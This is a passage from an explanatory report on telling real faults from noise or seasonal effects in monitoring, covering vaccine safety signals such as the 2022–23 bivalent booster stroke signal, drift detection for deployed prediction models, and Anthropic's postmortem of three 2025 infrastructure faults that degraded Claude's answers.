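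The proposed solution is to decide beforehand how many wrongly classified cases the test should tolerate. In the simplest version, the number of cases required for a signal rises by that amount. In simulations without this allowance, a net error of two cases increased the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 14%. An allowance of two lowered it to 4%, but it also delayed detection. When the data contained no errors, detecting a doubled risk took 70 cases on average with the allowance and 53 without it.

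The same delay appeared in real data on a product with a known side effect. At the first test, the usual method needed 16 cases in the treated group to raise a signal, and allowing for one misplaced case increased that to 17. The adjusted method cannot protect against more errors than researchers allow for, so they need to know how much their records usually change.

### A baseline from the wrong season

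A wrong expected count can create a signal even when the records are correct. Suppose the 10 expected cases come from a yearly average, but the illness is 40% more common than average in winter, when most people get the vaccine. The correct expected count is then 14. Observing 20 cases gives a statistic of 3.9 with the yearly baseline and 1.1 with the winter one, so the signal comes only from using the wrong baseline. In a single comparison, the chance of seeing 20 or more cases is 0.3% if μ is 10 and 8% if it is 14.

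A larger vaccination programme makes this problem worse. If the true rate is 40% above the baseline, each expected case adds about 0.07 to the statistic on average. The false signal will therefore probably appear by the time the expected count reaches 50 or 60 cases, and further winter data will strengthen it. It will fade if monitoring continues into spring.

Changes in record-keeping have the same effect. Davis describes an early test of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network through which US healthcare organisations and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study medical records. Around 2003, researchers used old data to check whether weekly monitoring would have found known differences between vaccines. They expected more seizures after the older whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough than after its acellular replacement, but found fewer.

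Recorded seizures had been rising, most likely because the health plans were collecting data more completely. For example, suppose 6 in 10,000 children had seizures after the older vaccine and 4 in 10,000 after the newer one. If the records captured half the seizures in the earlier years and 90% in the later years, the recorded rates would be 3 and 3.6 per 10,000. Once the researchers adjusted for the trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk, as expected.

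### Negative controls and calibration

Researchers can measure how often a method goes wrong by applying it to negative controls, outcomes the vaccine cannot plausibly cause. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, chose 93 such outcomes and tested four groups of vaccines in four large US databases. They compared the rate of each outcome after vaccination with its rate in the general population a year earlier. They also added simulated cases to create outcomes with a known increase in risk.

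The historical comparisons missed at most 20% of the simulated risks but wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of the negative controls, depending on the vaccine, database and method. Of the 13 analyses adjusted for age and sex, 12 still flagged at least 40% of these controls. People who get a vaccine have just visited a clinic, so Li and colleagues also tried measuring the background rate after an ordinary clinic visit. For the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine, this reduced the share of negative controls wrongly flagged from 100% to 50% in one database but increased it from 50% to 80% in another.

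Empirical calibration uses the errors on negative controls to correct the result for the outcome of interest. In a simple version, let δ be the average error in the logarithm of the relative risk, and ω the spread of those errors beyond what chance explains. If the estimate has standard error $s$, the calibrated test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\ln(\text{estimated relative risk}) - \delta}{\sqrt{s^2+\omega^2}}$$

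The term ω² works like τ² in the hierarchical model, because it does not shrink as the number of patients grows.

Suppose that, on the log scale, the average bias δ is 0.3, its standard deviation ω is 0.2 and the estimate's standard error $s$ is 0.15. An estimated relative risk of 1.8 is then 3.9 standard errors above no effect before calibration and 1.2 after. Calibration would cut the false-alarm rate from about 50% to 5%. But if the vaccine really increased the risk by half, the chance of detecting this would fall from 95% to 37%. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off. Calibration returned false alarms to the intended rate and increased the number of missed risks in every scenario they tested.

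Calibration also assumes that the negative controls are subject to the same errors as the outcome under study. Jeong and colleagues used one control, diverticulitis (an inflammation of the colon), and found no signal for it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a method that flags 40% of negative controls would still leave a single control unflagged 60% of the time.

### Choosing a better comparison

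Instead of correcting a historical comparison afterwards, researchers can choose a design in which more of the disturbing influences cancel:

| Design | Vaccinated people compared with | Influences that cancel | Influences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | people in earlier years | few, unless adjusted for | season, epidemics, changes in recording |
| Concurrent | similar people on the same date | season and recording trends | other differences between the groups |
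| Self-controlled | themselves at other times | lasting differences between people | season, and illness that delays vaccination |

A self-controlled case series includes only people who had the illness. Suppose researchers observe each person for 210 days and suspect a higher risk in the 21 days after vaccination. If the vaccine has no effect and the risk is otherwise constant, 10% of the cases should fall in those 21 days. If the vaccine doubles the risk during those days, the share should be 2 × 21 / (2 × 21 + 189), or about 18%. The effects of smoking, genes and chronic disease cancel as long as they are equal in both periods, as a shared regime effect does in a paired difference.

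The simple design fails if the illness affects later vaccination. For example, people who have just had a stroke may postpone their vaccine. Strokes will then be unusually rare shortly before vaccination, which makes the period afterwards look dangerous by comparison.

### The stroke signal of 2022–23

By 2023, the Datalink covered about 12.5 million people in nine healthcare organisations. *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro and Klein, 2023) describes how it monitored the bivalent boosters, which targeted both the original virus and Omicron. Every week, researchers compared people who were 1–21 days past their booster with similar people who, on the same date, were 22–42 days past theirs. A one-sided p-value below 0.01 counted as a signal.

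In late November 2022, a signal for ischemic stroke (a blockage that cuts off blood to part of the brain) appeared in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's booster. Strokes were almost twice as frequent in the first three weeks after the booster as in the next three (rate ratio 1.92). The signal was still present seven weeks later. The CDC and FDA (2023) announced it on 13 January but considered a real risk very unlikely and did not change their advice on vaccination.

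The ratio kept falling, as later presentations by Shimabukuro (2023) in February and Shimabukuro (2023), in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update*, in April show:

| Data up to | Strokes in days 1–21 | Strokes in days 22–42 | Adjusted rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2023 | 130 | 92 | 1.47 | 1.11 to 1.95 |
| 4 February 2023 | 143 | 117 | 1.36 | 1.05 to 1.76 |
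| 8 April 2023 | 158 | 145 | 1.26 | 0.99 to 1.60 |

The adjusted ratio accounts for how many people were in each interval on each date, so it differs from one count divided by the other. By April, the analysis had gone ten weeks without meeting the criterion for a signal.

Chance alone could plausibly have produced an excess somewhere. The Datalink monitored 23 outcomes for two vaccines in two adult age groups, which makes 92 comparisons. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one would be 60%. The real figure is uncertain because outcomes overlap, some are too rare to raise a signal, and researchers repeated the tests every week.

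Early signals also tend to be larger than the true effect. Suppose the two intervals contain equal numbers of people. With 50 strokes, a p-value below 0.01 requires at least 34 in the first interval, a ratio of 2.1. With 300 strokes, it requires only 171, a ratio of 1.3. If a real 30% increase raised a signal after 50 strokes, it would therefore look like at least a doubling and then seem to fade. A falling ratio is compatible with either no increase in risk or a small one.

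*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that false signals can also arise because the people who get a vaccine first can have a higher risk than those who follow. It gives the example of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early monitoring showed a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, but the increase did not persist.

### Too many strokes, or too few?

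The ratio behind the signal could be high because boosted people had many strokes in days 1–21 or because they had few in days 22–42, the comparison period. To find out which, the Datalink researchers compared boosted people with those who were eligible for the booster but had not had it. In data up to 10 December, the stroke rate of boosted people was 1.07 times that of unboosted people in days 1–21 (interval 0.89 to 1.28) and 0.76 times in days 22–42 (interval 0.60 to 0.95). Dividing 1.07 by 0.76 gives 1.41, close to the ratio behind the signal. Most of the apparent excess therefore came from unusually few strokes in the comparison period.

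This does not prove that the first three weeks were normal. If the booster had no effect on strokes at first and then prevented some, perhaps by preventing COVID-19, the stroke rate would be normal and then low. But people who choose a booster may be healthier to begin with. If their usual rate is 0.76 times that of unboosted people, then 1.07 represents a real increase. Both figures fit either explanation, just as one winter's average error fits many combinations of $b$ and $u_1$.

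The ratio for Moderna's similar booster was 1.12 in January, and according to the official statement the booster had not raised a signal. By April its ratio was 1.21, almost the same as Pfizer's 1.26. The similarity weakens the case for a fault specific to Pfizer's vaccine, but it could reflect either a flaw in the comparison or a small effect of both vaccines.

Errors in the diagnoses were not the main explanation. Researchers at one site read the medical charts of 24 patients recorded as having strokes and confirmed 22 as strokes or transient ischemic attacks (brief blockages of blood flow to the brain).

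### What other data showed

Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024), in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, ran a self-controlled study at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. They compared the first 21 days after vaccination with all other time between September 2022 and March 2023, rather than only with days 22–42. They used 3,049 strokes among people without the booster to adjust for the season, and modified the method to account for people postponing vaccination after a stroke.

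Of the 1,057 strokes among people who had Pfizer's booster, 103 fell in the first 21 days. The average observation period was 204 days, so about 109 would be expected if strokes were spread evenly. The adjusted relative rate was 0.90 (interval 0.73 to 1.12), and no subgroup had a significant increase in that period. There was no obvious dip afterwards either, with 109 strokes in days 22–42. The study is good evidence against a large increase, but it is not fully independent of the Datalink, because Kaiser Permanente Southern California is one of the Datalink's sites.

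Most other studies also found no increase. *Update on COVID-19 and influenza vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro, 2023) lists self-controlled studies in England and Israel and a French comparison with the earlier, single-strain vaccine. In the United States, the FDA monitored about 4.25 million Pfizer doses given to people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Slides published by the CDC show that this monitoring ended without a stroke signal. The monitoring compared stroke rates with those from 2019, so its result depended on 2019 being a suitable baseline.

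In *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration*, Gorenflo, Davis and colleagues (2023) matched 79,036 older recipients of Pfizer's bivalent booster with as many recipients of earlier boosters. The bivalent group had a 46% lower stroke rate in the first three weeks. However, the two groups mostly received their boosters about a year apart, when different coronavirus variants were circulating. Such a large difference may be due more to the different periods than to the vaccines. When the researchers counted only first-time strokes, the rates did not differ significantly.

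### The question of same-day influenza vaccination

Many older people received an influenza vaccine on the same day as their booster. In January, the Datalink researchers found that the excess was concentrated among people whose same-day influenza vaccine was high-dose or contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. This group had 40 strokes in days 1–21 and 20 in days 22–42, a ratio of 2.00. Among people without a same-day influenza vaccine, the ratio was 1.03.

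Again, the comparison interval had the unusual count. Based on the rate among unboosted people, the researchers expected 34.5 strokes in each three-week interval. At that rate, 40 or more strokes would occur by chance about one time in five, but the probability of 20 or fewer is less than 1%. The researchers also looked at this group only after the signal had appeared, using many of the same strokes, so the result did not independently confirm the signal. By April, the ratio had fallen to 1.59, with an uncertainty interval of 0.99 to 2.61.

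Other studies found increases after same-day vaccination, but in different groups or at different times. In the Medicare data, strokes were more frequent 22–42 days after Pfizer's booster was given with a high-dose or adjuvanted influenza vaccine. This was the interval with too few strokes in the Datalink. The Medicare study also found a small increase in that interval after these influenza vaccines alone.

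Xu and colleagues found no increase in strokes among people over 65 with same-day vaccination. Among younger people, the relative rate over 42 days was 2.13, with an interval from 1.01 to 4.46. After chart review confirmed only 24 of the 37 strokes in this group, the estimate rose to 2.34, but its interval widened to include 1 (0.97 to 5.65). The result was one of 27 overlapping estimates for Pfizer's booster over 42 days, so one or two significant increases could easily occur by chance.

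If same-day vaccination caused strokes through a single mechanism, the increase should appear in similar people at similar times. The lack of such a pattern is evidence against a large effect, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a small one. It is still unclear why the Datalink recorded so few strokes in days 22–42. Shimabukuro points out that strokes are seasonal, that the 2022–23 season had an unusual pattern of respiratory illness, and that unrecognised COVID-19 may have caused some strokes. An effect specific to that winter would be a one-off regime effect, which only data from later winters could confirm.

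### Signals that held

In 2010, an influenza vaccine called Fluvax caused fevers and seizures in Australian children. Emergency doctors in Western Australia raised the alarm on 12 April, and the authorities suspended influenza vaccination of young children on 23 April. Clothier, Lawrie and colleagues (2019), in *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination*, examined whether reports in another state, Victoria, could have revealed the problem sooner. They used the proportional reporting ratio, the share of reports about influenza vaccines that mention fever divided by the same share for other vaccines.

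The ratio and its statistical test both met the criteria for a signal by 28 March, 15 days before the doctors' alert. By 11 April, the ratio had risen from 2.1 to 2.3, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures the evidence against chance, had risen from 5.3 to 15.9. Both rose further the following week, but publicity may have prompted some of the later reports. Fluvax also had a significantly higher share of fever reports than other influenza vaccines that year, so the season alone could not explain the excess.

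The researchers had the advantage of knowing which vaccines and symptoms to examine. Still, over ten years of data, the method produced only one unexpected signal, for allergic reactions in 2011, and it faded after two weeks.

A seizure signal for the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine also held up. Davis reports that young children who had the combined vaccine were twice as likely to have a seizure (interval 1.43 to 2.73) as those who received the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. After further analyses confirmed the finding, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine.

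*CDC & FDA Identify Preliminary COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Signal* (2023) reports that the Datalink had by then found one true signal for COVID-19 vaccines, for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Unlike the stroke signal, it followed a consistent pattern. After the second dose of Pfizer's original vaccine, boys aged 12–17 had 146 cases of myocarditis or a related inflammation per million doses, compared with 19 for girls. After the first booster, the rates were 108 and 14. The signal also appeared in Korea, where Jeong and colleagues replayed the data month by month and found that signals for myocarditis and severe allergic reactions emerged before the regulator had acted on either.

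Researchers often do not run a separate follow-up study. Gandhi and colleagues, who all work for Pfizer, reviewed 18 rapid analyses of vaccine safety published between 2018 and mid-2024. Fourteen used historical rates. Six of the 18 included a robust follow-up study, and the other 12 reported signal detection alone, although some follow-up work may have appeared in separate papers, as it did for the stroke signal.

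## Can monitors of prediction models tell drift from a season?

Vaccine monitors count illnesses that doctors already record, but the outcomes a prediction model forecasts may take weeks to arrive, and some never do. Many teams therefore watch the model's inputs and outputs instead. They look for drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. A season can also change either one temporarily.

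### Inputs, outputs and errors

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of model monitoring. They distinguish changes in a model's inputs, changes in its predictions, and changes in the outcomes that go with given inputs, which they call concept drift. For the hospital's triage model, the available monitors are:

| Monitor | Data needed | What an alarm indicates | What it leaves open |
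|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | temperatures, pulses and other admission records | patients, or the way staff record them, differ from the reference period | whether the predictions are worse |
| Outputs | predicted risks | the mix of predictions has changed | whether the new predictions are wrong |
| Labelled errors | predicted risks and true outcomes (labels) | errors have grown | whether the growth will last |

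All three compare the present with a reference period, so none can distinguish a season from a lasting change unless that period includes earlier seasons of the same kind.

The input and output monitors can also miss a real deviation. If a mild influenza strain causes the usual fevers but sends fewer patients to intensive care, temperatures and predicted risks look normal while the model warns too often. Conversely, the number of feverish patients could triple without making the model less accurate. For an unchanged model, the output monitor mostly filters out input changes that barely affect the predictions. Unlike the input monitor, it may also react to a new model version.

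*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. The performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen for its clinical importance. The paper gives seasonal influenza as an example of label shift, in which an outcome becomes more common but the patients who have it look the same as before.

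Label shift can look like concept drift. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient has influenza, and that in every season 80% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If 2% of patients have influenza in summer, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.016/(0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. If 20% have it in winter, the probability is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. The probability of influenza given a fever changes with the season, even though the fever rate in each group stays the same. A model that ignores the date will make the same errors every winter, and a monitor that compares January with July will probably raise an alarm each year.

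In the earlier music-streaming example, a real change in behaviour and a data fault looked identical. The review by Leest and colleagues adds a third possibility, a marketing campaign for older shoppers that harmlessly skews a website's traffic for a while. The review recommends retraining the model if a competitor's flash sale has drawn younger users away. But flash sales are also temporary, so the retrained model could soon be wrong again.

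### Alarms on days when nothing changed

Input monitors can raise frequent false alarms even when the data has no seasonal pattern. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five detectors on a public dataset about adults' incomes, with 14 features (input variables) per person. Once a day for 30 simulated days, each detector compared a fixed reference set with a new random batch from the same data, so every alarm was false.

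One of the five was the population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into $B$ bins and compares the share of current cases in each bin, $p_k$, with the share of reference cases, $q_k$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{k=1}^{B} (p_k - q_k)\,\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The index is zero if all the shares match. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

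Random variation alone makes the index positive. When $p_k$ is close to $q_k$, the logarithm is roughly $(p_k - q_k)/q_k$, so the index is roughly $\sum (p_k-q_k)^2/q_k$. Multiplied by the number of current cases $n$, this sum is the standard chi-squared statistic, which averages $B-1$ when nothing has changed. With a large reference set, the expected index is therefore about

$$\frac{B-1}{n}$$

For ten bins and 50 cases, the approximation gives 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. The table compares the approximation with Singh's results, averaged over five repetitions. The predicted alarm days are for a monitor that alarms whenever any of 14 features exceeds 0.2, assuming the features are independent.

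| Cases per day | Expected index per feature | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days with the index | Alarm days with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The approximation explains the alarms at 50 cases a day but predicts far too few at 100 or more, probably because some values are rare. If a bin holds 2% of the reference cases, a batch of 100 will leave it empty about 13% of the time. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, software often substitutes a tiny share such as 0.0001. The empty bin then adds about 0.105 to the index, while the approximation assigns it only 0.02. Two such bins are enough to trigger an alarm. Instead of relying on the approximation, a hospital can draw many batches of its usual size from the reference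 data and set the threshold at a value that few of them exceed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adjusts for sample size automatically. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the share of patients below each age, and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. With 200 cases and a large reference set, a gap of about 0.10 is significant at the 5% level. With 20,000 cases, a gap of 0.01 is significant, so a busy hospital will get alarms for changes too small to matter.

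That test's low false-alarm rate in the table calls for some caution. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level among the features, greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Testing 14 independent features at 5% each should produce an alarm on about half of all days, yet the test alarmed on only 11 of 1,500 days across all batch sizes. The software probably applied a stricter level in both versions, so the results can't be used to judge how the uncorrected test would behave.

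A detector that raises few false alarms may also miss real changes. When Singh gradually raised people's ages in the data over ten days, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 30% of those days for a shift of five years and 90% for a shift of twenty. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all the features together, had few false alarms but never detected the change, even at twenty years.

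*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested detectors on batches of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on images from a different collection. Larger batches generally made the change easier to detect, but results varied by detector, classifier and image collection. The detection rate counts only batches in which the data had changed. By that measure alone, the stability index at 50 cases a day would look excellent because it alarms every day.

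### What a season does to an input monitor

Singh drew every batch independently from one fixed population, so the false-alarm experiment measured only case noise. Real winter days share influences. In the earlier triage example, 20% of patients had a fever in the trials and 50% in winter. With two bins, fever and no fever, the index is

$$0.3 \times \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + (-0.3)\times\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} \approx 0.42$$

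That is twice the alarm threshold. Adding more patients to the sample will not bring it down, because the mix really has changed. The monitor will alarm every winter, whether or not the model's predictions are worse.

If the hospital uses earlier winters as the reference and 45% of those patients had a fever, the index falls to 0.01. The monitor can then detect an unusual winter, but the reference has the same weaknesses as any baseline built from a few winters.

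### Getting more from a few labels

Monitoring errors directly requires true outcomes, which can be expensive. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has time to read only 100 of 1,600 discharge letters. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements such labels with a second model's judgements. The method has four steps:

1. A second model labels all the cases, including those that a person has checked.
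2. The monitor calculates the average loss on the unchecked cases, treating the second model's labels as correct.
3. It uses the checked cases to measure how far those labels distort the average, and corrects for the difference.
4. It adds the corrected figure to the running risk and applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule.

With $N$ unchecked and $n$ checked cases, the simplest version of the estimate is

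$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss according to the true label and $\tilde\ell$ the loss according to the second model.

For example, the second model flags 5% of the 1,500 unchecked letters as faulty. Of the 100 checked letters, the reviewer flags six, and the second model flags four of those six and no others. The estimate is 5% + (6% − 4%) = 7%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The reviewer's labels alone would give 6%, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

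A poor second model makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still correct on average because the checked letters show the model's errors. The full method limits this noise by weighting the second model's labels based on how useful they have been so far.

The gains in the paper's experiments were modest. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. In an image-recognition test, the error passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 using true labels alone, while a method without any true labels never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using true labels alone. An alarm at step 500 requires 500 true labels and 7,500 unlabelled cases, which is a lot for a small deployment. The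 default setting also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and reducing that chance would lengthen the wait.

The guarantee holds only if the checked cases are a random sample from each step. If the reviewer reads only letters that doctors complained about, the correction will be wrong. New labels must also keep arriving, because last summer's labels cannot correct the second model's mistakes about this winter's letters. As with any test of the running risk, one difficult winter can trigger an alarm.

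### Disagreement as a substitute for labels

Another approach needs no outcomes after deployment. The idea is that models which fit the same training data will agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this into a test:

1. **Train.** Developers build a model whose last layer holds a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The average over these settings gives the deployed model's prediction, and sampling from them gives many alternative predictions.
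2. **Calibrate.** They draw many batches from held-out data. For each batch, they record the highest rate at which any set of alternative predictions disagrees with the deployed model.
3. **Deploy.** They calculate the same figure for a batch of new cases. If it falls in the top 10% of the recorded values, the monitor alarms.

The researchers tried the method on three datasets where they knew that the model performed worse on the new cases. These are the average detection rates:

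| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Ten cases can therefore be enough if the change is as clear as it was in the tissue images. The heart-disease results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 to 33 percentage points. This variation may be why the rate appears to fall when the batch grows from 10 to 20.

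Nguyen and colleagues also used real hospital records to test a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained it on patients from before 2018 and followed it through later half-year periods. Its performance hardly fell, and the monitor raised few alarms. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance clearly dropped and the monitor detected it. The first result is encouraging about slow change over the years, but it is weak evidence about seasons, because a half-year average could hide an error confined to January and February.

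The method's theory assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A mild influenza strain changes that relation but leaves the inputs looking normal, so the alternative predictions disagree no more than before and the monitor raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that some harmful changes in the inputs do not increase the highest disagreement rate. The monitor detects these changes about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases it processes.

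Calibration can cause the opposite problem, false alarms caused by the season. If the held-out data cover a whole year, each random batch mixes the seasons, but a live batch comes from only one. For example, a simplified monitor might have a single alternative model, which disagrees with the deployed model on 4% of patients without fever and 12% of patients with fever. If a fifth of patients have a fever over the year, the usual disagreement rate is 5.6%. In a winter when half have a fever, it is 8%. With batches of 500 patients, the alarm threshold would be about 6.9%, and roughly four in five winter batches would exceed it even if the deployed model was equally accurate all year, because the threshold allows for case noise but not for the regime effect. Calibrating on batches that each come from a single week or month would help if the held-out data include enough winters.

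### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days does not have complete results for January discharges until early March, so winter may be over before staff can confirm an error in the model's winter predictions.

Incomplete results can also look like a model fault. If a patient returns on the third day, the hospital knows the outcome immediately, but it must wait 30 days to confirm that a patient did not return. Among patients discharged last week, every known outcome is a readmission. A dashboard that counts outcomes as they arrive will make the model seem to underestimate risk, especially when the number of discharges is rising. The hospital can avoid this by counting only patients who left at least 30 days ago, but this makes the monitor slower.

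In the focus groups of Leest and colleagues, practitioners from a bank and an online retailer also said that feedback came too late to be useful. One industrial technology team asked affected customers whether the system's intervention had been appropriate. Another team wanted to collect such feedback, but its product had no way for users to give it.

### Outcomes that the model changes

Van Calster and colleagues pointed out that acting on a model's warnings can make the model look biased. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) study a hypothetical readmission model whose warnings prompt doctors to schedule a follow-up appointment within five days.

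Suppose the model correctly predicts that 40 of 100 flagged patients would return without a follow-up appointment, and that an appointment halves each patient's risk. If 80 of them get one, the expected number of readmissions is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4 = 24, so the model seems to overestimate risk by 16 percentage points. If a staff shortage in January leaves time for only 20 appointments, the expected number rises to 36 and the model seems more accurate. This seasonal change in the model's error would come entirely from the hospital's staffing.

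Looking only at patients without an appointment would underestimate the risk among flagged patients, because doctors will tend to skip the follow-up for those who seem healthier than their scores suggest. Feng and colleagues consider two remedies. In the first, the hospital chooses at random who gets an appointment, with known probabilities, and gives more weight to patients who received the less common option. Suppose each of 100 flagged patients has a 20% chance of no appointment, and 20 go without one. Each of those 20 counts five times, so eight readmissions among them imply 40 among all 100, which is the correct figure. But the estimate uses only 20 patients, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points.

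The alternative is to estimate those probabilities from records of how doctors usually respond. This works only if the records include every patient characteristic that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The hospital also has to watch for changes in the doctors' behaviour, because probabilities estimated in a quiet autumn will be wrong in a busy January. And if doctors nearly always act on the model's warnings, there are hardly any untreated high-risk patients to learn from.

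Feng and colleagues compared monitors in twelve simulated settings where patients' risk suddenly rose after the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for everyone, but only because treatment had already made the model look worse before the risk rose. In some other settings it was among the slowest. The most powerful of the monitors that accounted for treatment tested for overconfident predictions in subgroups of patients. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since the model may have been overconfident about a small group from the start. Randomising treatment sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others.

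Staff can also make a model look better than it is. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a related case study on predicting nausea after surgery. Nurses may be more likely to record nausea in patients whom the model rated high-risk, which makes its predictions appear to come true. The paper suggests that hospitals may be willing to randomise treatment because nausea is not life-threatening.

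Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a post-deployment surveillance plan, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The agency's public reports of harm do not make up for the missing plans. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found many missing, vague or inaccurate entries. The reports also omit how well a device's training data represent its patients, which an investigator would want to know early if a tool failed only in winter or only in one hospital.

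### How practitioners judge a shift

Companies with live monitoring face the same ambiguity. In five of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, participants reported difficulty telling technical failures from harmless shifts. One team knew that about 5% of its predictions should be positive. It would treat a jump to 20% as a clear warning, but could not tell from the jump alone whether the population or the model had changed.

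The practitioners described several ways to narrow down the cause of a shift, such as tracking predictions separately for different groups of customers. One team that did this saw a shift affect every group, though some had more false positives and others more false negatives. That pattern suggested an internal fault, which the team traced to an outage in a system that supplied its data. A national holiday would more likely have affected only one country. A shift across all groups is a useful clue but not conclusive, because an influenza season can affect every ward of a hospital at once.

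One team also reduced false alarms by treating a shift as important only if several measures moved together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. A joint shift suggested a data fault. The method would be less useful for a fault that fills gaps with plausible numbers, since the share of missing values would stay normal.

Teams could use records of software changes to tell many faults from seasonal shifts, but they rarely connect those records to their alerts. One practitioner said their team stored every configuration version but did not automatically compare the dates of changes with sudden shifts in the data. Participants from the same company spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how the system loaded its source data. To explain shifts caused by outside events, several teams relied on business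 analysts who happened to know about a marketing campaign or a supply problem. Some had no system for recording such events, so the explanation for one year's shift might be lost by the time it recurred.

Automatic retraining makes this lack of context harmful. The practitioner whose model adapted to a transient event and got worse when the event ended said this happened often. The length of the training window affects how much a single season can skew predictions. Suppose the true rate of intensive care is 8% in winter and 12% in the other seasons, with equal numbers of patients in each season. A model retrained in March on the latest three months will predict about 8% in spring, four points too low. One retrained on twelve months will predict about 11%, one point too low. But if the rate has fallen to 8% for good, predictions based on the longer window will not fully reach 8% until the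 following winter.

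## How have faults in language models been mistaken for noise?

A language model's answers vary even when nothing is wrong, because it picks words partly at random and users ask different things every day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two investigations of complaints that its staff could not at first distinguish from this ordinary variation. Each time, several faults had caused the complaints, affecting different users at different times.

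### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025, but staff did not open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system shared work among servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

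The second fault began on 25 August, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third arose when new code, deployed at about the same time, exposed an error in the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips. This error sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

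The three faults had different symptoms and rates on each platform, and together they looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Different evidence helped to explain each one:

- **Routing.** Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. The postmortem credits users' descriptions of specific changes with helping to isolate the faults, without naming the clue that exposed this one.
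- **Strange characters.** A working model almost never puts Thai into an English answer, so the symptom itself suggested a fault in how the servers chose tokens. Other companies' platforms that offered the same models did not have the problem. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Compiler.** Engineers wrote a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Until then the fault had been hard to pin down, because it depended on details such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

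The evidence for the compiler fault was stronger for some models than for others. Engineers saw the fault directly in Haiku 3.5, and user reports about Opus 3 matched it. The engineers never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too as a precaution.

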